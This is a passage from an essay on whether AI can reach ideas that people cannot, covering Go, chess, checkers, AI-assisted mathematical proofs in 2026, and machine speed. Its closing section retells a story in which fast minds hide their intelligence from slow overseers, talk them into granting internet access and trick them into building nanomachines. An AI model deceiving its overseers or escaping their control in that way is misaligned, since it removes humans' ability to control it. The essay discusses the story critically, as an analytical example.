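Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than a player's other moves at the same stage of a game. Afterwards, the novel moves improved by 1.11 points and the other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

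Players probably improved partly by memorising the machine's moves, but they also seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions. About 40% of moves in the archive match KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues left those out, the rest showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

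There is also some evidence that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. The soldiers did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

### A limit or a slow search?

Professionals may have stopped improving because they had reached the limit of what people can understand about Go, or because they were finding better ideas very slowly.

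Players quickly absorbed the ideas they learned from the machines, so they must already have been capable of understanding them. In a study by Choi and colleagues, which *Computers and chess masters* also describes, the quality of play began to rise after a free program came out in early 2017 and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained the most.

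The flat line may also hide some progress. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so their graph mostly compares each player's play with their own play in other years. The line would still be flat if every generation had started out stronger than the last and then stayed at the same level. When researchers ran a program similar to AlphaGo Zero on human games from the last 300 years, its moves matched the players' moves more often in more recent games. So human play had been moving towards the machine's long before the machine existed.

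The machine also had far more practice. DeepMind trained the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero on 29 million games. At 60 moves per game, the 5.8 million professional moves come from about 98,000 games over 71 years. At that rate, 29 million games would take about 21,000 years. This makes a slow search a plausible explanation, but it isn't an estimate of how long people would have needed, because they learn much more from each game than a program does and the archive leaves out private practice and all amateur games.

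Players stopped improving again after two years, when they were still far weaker than the programs. Part of the remaining gap is probably calculation, which people could make up for by taking more time per move. Part of it may be judgement that people can't acquire, or that nobody has yet found a good way to teach. The ratings of professional moves don't distinguish between these possibilities.

After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat that version by 89 games to 11, so the version that beat Ke Jie was evidently also a long way from perfect play.

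### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In chess, researchers have tried to extract a machine's ideas directly and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in AlphaZero's neural network, which was trained without human games. This gives some support to the inevitabilists, who expect successful investigators of the same subject to reach equivalent results. But the researchers were looking for concepts that people already had, and such a search will miss any others.

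Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the others. They had a reason to expect some. They compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games, and in two late layers of the network AlphaZero's positions varied in more independent ways. Their method works roughly as follows:

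1. AlphaZero explores possible continuations from a position. The researchers take the line of play it rates highest and several lines it rates lower.
2. Inside the network, each position in these lines is a long list of numbers. The researchers look for a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that gives a higher weighted total along the best line than along the others at every step. Those weights are a candidate concept.
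3. They collect other positions to which the same weights apply and train a second AI on them. If it doesn't get better at positions of this kind, they discard the concept as unteachable.
4. They check whether patterns in AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than patterns in human games do. If not, they discard it as already known.
5. They turn the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

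Suppose the network used only three numbers to represent each position. It represents a position in the best line as (2, 5, 1) and the matching position in a worse line as (2, 3, 4). A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives totals of 5 and 3. If the second number is also higher in the best line at all the remaining steps, it is a candidate concept, although nobody yet knows what it measures.

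In one of the puzzles, White's queen and rooks are in position to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero retreats the queen to White's back row to regroup on the other side. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters took part, including former and current world champions. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

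These numbers are too small to prove much. If the phases were equally long, each had 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle out of 16 and the largest was five out of 12. Even if the teaching had no effect, all four players would improve by luck about one time in 16. Practice could also have helped them, or the last puzzles could have been easier. A right answer meant the move AlphaZero would play, so the scores don't show whether the players would win more games. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

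The experiment also couldn't have identified an idea beyond human understanding. Its third step removed any concept that was hard to teach even to another AI. If a grandmaster failed to learn one of the remaining concepts, nobody could tell whether it was too foreign to human thinking or a dozen examples were too few. The concepts the players did learn were fairly close to what they already knew. Schut and colleagues think these concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional chess principles. People learn early which ideas suit which positions, but AlphaZero trained without those habits.

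### Endgames: certain but unexplained

AlphaZero's moves are very good, but nobody can prove that they are the best. Near the end of a chess game, when few pieces are left, a computer can find moves that are certainly the best by working backwards:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every position in which Black is already in checkmate.
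3. It marks every position in which White has a move that leads to one of those. White wins these in one move.
4. It marks every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position where White can win in one.
5. It continues in the same way, one move further from checkmate each time, until it finds no new positions.

The program finds Black's wins in the same way, and the positions it hasn't marked are draws. A king and queen against a lone king can be arranged in roughly 37,000 ways, and each extra piece multiplies the number by about 60. The resulting tables, called endgame tablebases, now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are 424 trillion positions with seven pieces.

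The tables showed that experts had long been wrong about some endgames. In 1851 two analysts published a defence they thought would let a knight hold out against two bishops. More than a century later, a table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take up to 78 moves.

People can learn some of what the tables contain easily enough. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook, using his table to choose the defending moves. Players considered this a routine win, and with perfect play it takes at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. Browne had 50 moves and failed. He studied the endgame, tried again, and captured the rook on his 50th move. Another grandmaster, John Nunn, later wrote three books of endgame analysis based on tables like Thompson's.

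The longest wins are harder to learn from. In one seven-piece position, White can force checkmate in 549 moves, the longest win in any of the complete tables. Nobody has finished the eight-piece tables, but in 2021 a researcher found an eight-piece position in which the winner needs 584 moves just to reach checkmate, a decisive capture or a promotion. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and wrote that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

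In one sense the tables do have a short explanation. Anyone who knows the rules can follow the five steps above, and a programmer can write them out in a few pages. But the steps explain only how the program reached its answers. A player wants a quick way to get from a particular position to its result, and such methods exist for some simple endgames. For example, to find out without counting moves whether a king can catch a pawn running to promote, players imagine a square whose side is the pawn's remaining path. If the king can step into the square, it catches the pawn.

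Perhaps the 549-move win has no such shortcut, and each move is right only because of the whole tree of replies behind it. This would be a difference in understanding like the one that may hold for the 200-terabyte proof, but neither has been proven. A better analyst might see a plan in those moves, as Nunn did in some of the shorter wins.

A quality superintelligence might have the same trouble. If a win has no explanation shorter than the calculation, a more capable mind could only do the calculation faster or hold more of it in memory.

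### Checkers: what the experts already knew

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) solved the whole game of checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to list, so they worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Then they searched forwards from the start until every line of play they needed reached one of those positions.

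The researchers could skip most of the game because, to prove that a player can at least draw, they needed only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, one for every five million in the game. The project began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was too hard for the computers of the day, and resumed in 2001. By then, tables that had taken seven years to compute took a month.

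Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, as grandmasters had believed for decades. The best of those grandmasters, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, the only errors they found were unimportant ones in the human analysis.

Checkers players had therefore come close to the best possible play on their own, while professional Go players had not. Yet both communities were confident, experienced and no longer changing their play much. So when experts stop improving, they may be near the best possible result or all missing the same thing, and it is hard to tell which until somebody stronger appears.

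The proof itself is a simple case of a difference in the time and labor required. At one position a minute, a single person would need 190 million years to do the forward search, while the 8 billion clerks could do it in about nine days if the work divided perfectly. A society with ordinary computers did it. The checkers solution and the chess tables fall within the unaided human baseline, but AlphaZero, which found its own way to judge positions, does not.

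The proof also gives people very little they can use at the board. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007), on a website for players, observed that anyone can now draw every game if they have a very powerful computer, an enormous database and some sophisticated code.

### How far games resemble science

People could, in principle, work out the result of any board game. Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and people with enough time and paper could settle them all by working backwards from the end of the game. Games can therefore show differences in effort, recognition and understanding, but not whether human thinking has an absolute limit.

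Games also make it unusually easy to recognize a good new idea. Go players didn't need a theory to accept the machine's strange moves, because they could watch it win with them. They could also try a move themselves and find out within hours whether it worked. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

The same conditions help the machine get so far ahead. The rules of Go are complete and fit on a page, so a program can play millions of practice games without a real board. Scientists don't have the complete rules of a living cell, and a machine that practised on a faulty simulation would become expert in the simulation rather than the cell, so it would have to wait for experiments as people do. A machine's lead over people may therefore be larger in games than in science.

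But games may also make people look better than they are at learning from machines. Every good idea in chess can be expressed as a legal move, and players already know all the legal moves. Schut and colleagues didn't need new language to pass on a machine's knowledge because grandmasters are good at picking up patterns from examples, but they accept that other fields may require it. If a scientific theory depended on a concept that nobody had yet formed, readers would have to acquire the concept before they could understand the theory.

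## AI results in mathematics and science compared with human work

The next step in a proof may be to define something new, so mathematicians can't choose from a fixed list of legal moves as chess players can. But a proof checker's result is as clear as the result of a chess game. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. For each result, we can ask how long people had worked on the problem, whether the method was new, who could check the answer, and whether people soon matched it.

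### Robbins's law and Strassen's record

In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether one law of logic implies all the other laws of "and", "or" and "not", provided that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The law is that n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) is always the same as x, where x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x". Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, worked on the problem and gave it to his students, but nobody solved it.

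In 1996, William McCune's program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof of the Robbins conjecture in about eight days. It derived equations from Robbins's law until it reached one that mathematicians already knew would complete the proof. The proof was short enough to check by hand, and several people rewrote it to make it easier to follow. McCune wrote the rules of the search, so the result falls within the unaided human baseline.

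A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

In October 2022 Google DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, a system based on AlphaZero that treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. It found a method for 4-by-4 matrices that needs only 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the number for 5-by-5 matrices from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer cut it to 95 by improving AlphaTensor's method with a search technique of their own.

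DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It uses a language model to propose changes to programs and an automatic test to select which ones to keep. It produced a method for multiplying 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first general method to need fewer than Strassen's 49. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 in 1970, but it works only when a × b equals b × a. This is true of numbers but not of grids, so Waksman's method, unlike Strassen's, can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger grids. About a month after the announcement, three French researchers adapted AlphaEvolve's method so that it doesn't need complex numbers.

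People improved on both machines' results almost at once, but they started from those results. Their speed shows that they could understand and extend the new methods, but not how long they would have taken to get below 49 by themselves, which nobody had managed in 56 years.

### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a vice president of the AI company OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that its model GPT-5 had solved ten of them. GPT-5 had actually found papers, unknown to Bloom, in which people had already solved them.

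In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model used a branch of mathematics that people had developed but never successfully applied to the problem, according to Quanta Magazine, and within days related techniques had led to solutions of other important problems.

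In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company hasn't said how many, so a success rate is hard to work out. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two other AI models proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions after the announcement. Part of the difficulty had apparently been knowing which problem to try.

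A fixed set of problems avoids this selection. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose as some of the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open on his website. He included only conjectures for which a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

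The best of the five systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%). This is a low score, but no mathematician had settled either conjecture, and the whole run cost at most $20,400, or $300 per conjecture. By 29 October the number settled had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts attempts by anyone, including those with larger budgets.

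Many of those solutions came from "The Drop", mathematicians' name for the 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in the release. Many came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors, so readers can't treat all of the results as established.

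### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven "Millennium" problems. One of them asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, if a smooth force pushes the fluid. The case with such a force is one of the official versions of the problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years.

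OpenAI had some groups of AI agents try to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others try to prove the opposite. While they worked, another group of nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

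The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 100 billion words. If a mathematician thinks at 200 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, that is about 4,000 years of work. At $100,000 a year, that work would cost $400 million. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost OpenAI $6 million to $10 million. A word of the model's reasoning may be worth more or less than a word of a mathematician's, so this comparison is very rough, but it suggests that a large profession could supply this much thinking.

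People were also close to a solution. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. But they were also using AI tools, so their progress isn't evidence of what people could do without AI.

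OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it helps, because it suggests that a solution is close enough to be worth spending money to find. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than the rumour revealed. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release and points out that the proofs differ.

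The Lean code compiled, which confirms only the code itself, and mathematicians generally accept the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the model may have found two proofs, with the paper explaining one and the code verifying the other.

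Readers have learned little from the paper so far. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI himself, complained to NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could still advance the field after serious rewriting.

On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper with a stronger claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed even if nothing pushes it. AI had helped them again. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared, nobody outside their team had checked the result, and they hadn't released the numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

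### Ten Balabans

OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It published the model's arguments for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many theorists had relied on this hypothesis, which is roughly that a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve. If the disproof is correct, some searches need fewer steps than experts believed, though P and NP could still differ.

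The third claim was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem has two parts, and OpenAI claimed only the first, that the theory has a sound mathematical definition. In November a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and was satisfied. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

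The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, the machine and human society differed only in the effort they needed, and by a fairly small amount. But the profession had only one person like Balaban, and the proof came more than thirty years after his work. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the second part, about the masses of the particles in the theory, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

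### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error for primes below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true, and they have proved many theorems that depend on it.

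On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

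The method is partly old. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying that the argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had found a new proof for an easier version of the problem, about polynomials instead of whole numbers. He put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions.

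Mathematicians use a polynomial's derivatives to check whether it has a repeated zero, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge chose an approach that might get around this, which led him and Claude to try a chain of operations called theta lifts. Each lift partly substitutes for a repeated zero. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Counting the primes up to X takes about √X lifts, or 1,000 if X is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) divides the proof into 14 components and lists tools from several areas of number theory. People invented most of these tools, but nobody had combined them this way.

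Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand everything in the proof. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten seconds a line, one person could read the code in about 24 working years, compared with 250,000 years for the 200-terabyte colouring proof. A hundred mathematicians could split up the code and read it in three months, but they would still have to work out which lines mattered.

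Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), compares the achievement to finding the right book in a library of all possible books, an image he borrows from the mathematician Daniel Litt. Now that people have the book, they can try to read it. The library resembles the clerk's list of all texts. Calegari later agreed with a critic that the image gives Alpöge too little credit.

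Experts had badly misjudged how soon a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come. In August, Claude proved a weaker related result, and Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that none of the approaches it used could lead to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches, but a different one succeeded three months later. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Since experts couldn't predict whether a proof was three months or 24 years away, they can't say with much confidence whether mathematicians would have needed another 50 years or 500 without AI.

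The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has written a rival draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It is more than 900 pages long, and he had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is far from ready. Persiflage is sceptical, partly because of rumours about Masullo's earlier claims, but admits that he has never met Masullo and could be wrong. If the draft leads to a correct proof, the Riemann hypothesis will be another case of multiple discovery, by one person working without AI and another working with it.

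### An enzyme and two rejected studies

AI results outside mathematics are harder to compare with human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already made at least part of the discovery. Anyone can rerun a proof checker, but an outsider can't easily separate Claude's contribution to this discovery from the group's.

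In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors tested a broader skill by giving AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the researchers may prefer work that resembles their own. The study is still evidence that a system can be good at carrying out experiments and much worse at turning them into research that experts accept.

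### Faster, or beyond what people would have found?

The table summarises the main results.

| Result | How long people had tried | Was the method new? | Who could check it | Did people match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins problem, 1996 | About 60 years | No, a fast search | Anyone patient, by hand | They rewrote the proof |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Decades | New formulas | Anyone who multiplied them out | They improved one within days |
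| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 56 years | New formulas | Anyone who multiplied them out | They extended it in about a month |
| Unit distances, 2026 | 80 years | A known field, new to the problem | Specialists | Related methods solved other problems |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | About 90 years | Hard to tell from the paper | Lean, with specialists still reading | A stronger claim, with AI help |
| Yang–Mills, first part, 2026 | Decades | Partly, built on Balaban | Lean and five physicists | Not yet |
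| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 167 years | A new combination of mostly known tools | Lean | An unfinished draft without AI |
| Enzyme system, 2026 | Four years, by one group | Disputed | Laboratories | The group says it had studied it first |

One reading of these results is that the machines apply familiar methods faster and to more problems than people do. The Yang–Mills proof fits this reading best, because an expert has said how many people it would have taken. Human experts also neglect some approaches that they could use. Two of the results disproved what many specialists believed, and people seldom spend a career trying to refute something they think is true. OpenAI could assign agents to both sides of the Navier–Stokes problem at once, which mathematicians could also do but usually don't.

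On the other reading, these are early signs of results that people would not have found. The best evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted 167 years of work by some of the best mathematicians. A specialist who helped find the proof couldn't follow all of it, and it combines more areas of number theory than most people master. But people have mastered each of those areas, and there is no sign that the proof contains a concept human minds can't form. A well-organised group working for a century may be able to produce such a proof, even if no one person could in an ordinary career.

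A search through all texts would eventually find every formal proof, so a machine's proofs can show that it needs less time or effort than people do, but not that it can prove things they never could. They might still reveal a difference in understanding. If specialists can explain a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a few hundred pages within several years, it will have been obscure only temporarily, like the computer proof of the Robbins conjecture. If they still can't explain it after fifty years, that will be some evidence of a lasting difference, though a better explanation could still turn up later.

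### What the models learned from people

A mathematician can work without ever seeing Claude's results, but Claude depends on mathematicians' work because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including much of published mathematics. When a model combines Stepanov's idea with tools from other areas, it draws on centuries of work that people without AI also have. Its success therefore shows what somebody could do with the existing literature after reading nearly all of it, which no human has done.

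Epoch AI can rule out that the models it tested copied known proofs of the 68 Erdős conjectures, because none had a known proof in August 2026 and the models' training data ended before then. But the training data could still have included a paper with the crucial lemma, or a discussion that suggested the right approach. Private conversations are even harder to trace. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models.

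A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on texts from before 1900 and see whether it discovered relativity. If it did, we would learn only that the ideas of 1900 were enough to reach relativity, which physicists have already shown by discovering it themselves. AlphaGo Zero depended less on human work, because it learned Go without human games by playing against itself, but no model can practise chemistry or economics that way.

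These systems are also far from superintelligence. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Alpöge chose the approach that led to the Riemann proof, and people at OpenAI chose the problems and decided when to move agents between them. A superintelligence could do at least as much as these systems have done, and their failures don't show what it would be unable to do. The famous results all answered questions that people had already asked. A superintelligence might choose its own questions, and we can't tell from these results whether people would ever have thought of them.

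## Speed and scale: results that must arrive in time

A mathematical proof that arrives fifty years late is still valid, and the only loss is fifty years without it. But some results count only if they arrive by a certain time. Some people therefore argue that a large enough advantage in speed or scale has the effect of a difference in kind, even if a slower mind could have every thought the faster one has.

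### What a deadline changes

Forecasts, moves in a contest, and many plans have deadlines. A plan for deflecting an asteroid, for example, is useless once the asteroid has hit.

Suppose a machine works s times as fast as human society and the deadline is D. Only the machine can finish on time a job that would take people longer than D but no longer than s × D. If s is 10,000 and D is one week, these are the jobs that would take people between one week and 192 years. Raising s widens this range, but people can also do any of these jobs if there is no deadline.

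People can get around some deadlines by working in advance. Chess players memorise openings, and governments write emergency plans. This works only if they can guess what they will face. If the right plan depends on twenty yes-or-no facts that nobody knows yet, they may need to prepare 1,048,576 versions of it. In a contest, a faster opponent can also keep changing the situation, so that each plan is out of date by the time people finish it.

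Whether being too slow is a difference in kind depends on whether we count the deadline as part of the output. Suppose people can write a text, but not by Friday. If the output is just the text, they can produce it late. If the output is the text by Friday, extra time after Friday doesn't help. Both descriptions are fair, but missing a deadline isn't evidence about which ideas people can understand.

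### Ten thousand years in one

The figure of 10,000 comes from the hardware estimate on the If Anyone Builds It website. The estimate allows a thousand transistor operations in a row for each neural spike, which would be enough if the spike's strength changed a thousand times along its route and each change depended on the last.

The thousand operations cover the information a spike carries, but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that scientists disagree about how much computing that process takes, but considers it unlikely that the shortest possible chain of steps is much longer than a thousand. If determining whether to fire and carrying the spike together took 10,000 steps, the machine would be 1,000 times as fast as a person instead of 10,000 times. The estimate also doesn't cover copying a brain down to its proteins.

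The time signals take to travel probably wouldn't prevent a machine from running 10,000 times as fast as a brain. A nerve signal takes very roughly a hundredth of a second to cross the brain, so a signal would have a millionth of a second to cross the machine. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could fill a large building.

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do 10,000 years of thinking in a year, and more than a year of thinking in an hour. It would finish the 33,300 years of research in the economic example in about three years and four months, if research required only thought.

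Present systems are far from this. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort produced roughly 100 billion words in 88 hours. If 10,000 agents wrote all of them, each agent wrote about 1,900 words a minute, or nine times the 200 words a minute we assumed for a mathematician. Most of the advantage came from the number of agents rather than the speed of each.

### A thousand specialties in one mind

Besides speed, breadth of knowledge could matter before a deadline. A single mind might know what a thousand specialists know separately. The specialists can share what they know, but this takes time. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs. If everyone is always in a one-hour conversation with one other person, covering every pair takes 999 hours, or about half a working year. There are about 166 million possible groups of three, and an hour-long meeting of each would take about 250 years of full-time work.

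If one mind knew all thousand fields and spent a second on each group of three, it would finish in a little over five years, or in less than five hours at 10,000 times human speed. In practice, both human society and such a mind would skip most combinations because they are obviously useless. But people need some knowledge of two fields to tell whether combining them would be useless.

A second advantage is in long chains of thought, which a single mind can follow without the handovers that troubled the programmers in Ought's relay. At 10,000 times human speed, it would finish 1,000 years of continuous work in about five weeks, though it would need a good enough memory to keep hold of the idea. Today's language models can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs they too have to write notes for themselves.

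Each new surgeon has to train for years, however many surgeons there are already, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI program in minutes. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that AIs could trade experiences. If a million copies each spent a day learning something different and could share it perfectly, each would gain about 2,700 years of experience by evening. Perfect sharing is a big assumption, though, and copies of one mind would also share its blind spots.

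Human society has slower versions of all three in its conferences, textbooks and schools. These advantages therefore seem only to save time and effort, except where an idea has too many interacting parts for people to divide it up.

### Three days for the aliens

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) shows what a very large difference in speed might be like from both sides. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy start to brighten or dim in a pattern, one star per second.

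After about a month and a half, the astronomers have a grid of 4,194,304 binary digits. The best minds on Earth study it for ten years and are left with two theories. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it is a step in a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops cell by cell according to fixed rules. Then a second grid arrives, which fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and rules out the leading versions of the automaton theory. A third grid shows how the movements change, and by the fifth, the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

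The grids are frames of a video. Their senders live in a universe with different physics, are running ours as a simulation, and think far more slowly than we do. Thousands of years later, people realise that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". A million years after that, the aliens explain how to reply. People hide how clever they are, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humans.

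The humans in the story are therefore about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, which is six million times the 10,000-fold advantage in the hardware estimate. With a 10,000-fold advantage, they would have had 82 years in those three days, and the frames would have arrived less than a minute apart for them. The humans are also smarter than the aliens, whose Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

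The story also supports both sides of the argument. To the aliens, the attack would look like the work of minds beyond their comprehension. But the "superintelligence" behind it is human society, with ordinary births, deaths and handovers, given enough time. The story's premise is that such a society could achieve something astonishing, so the story can't also be evidence that a machine would achieve something society never could.

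Yudkowsky's own moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the theory it thought most likely. In theory, each binary digit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen digits could pick out one theory from a million.

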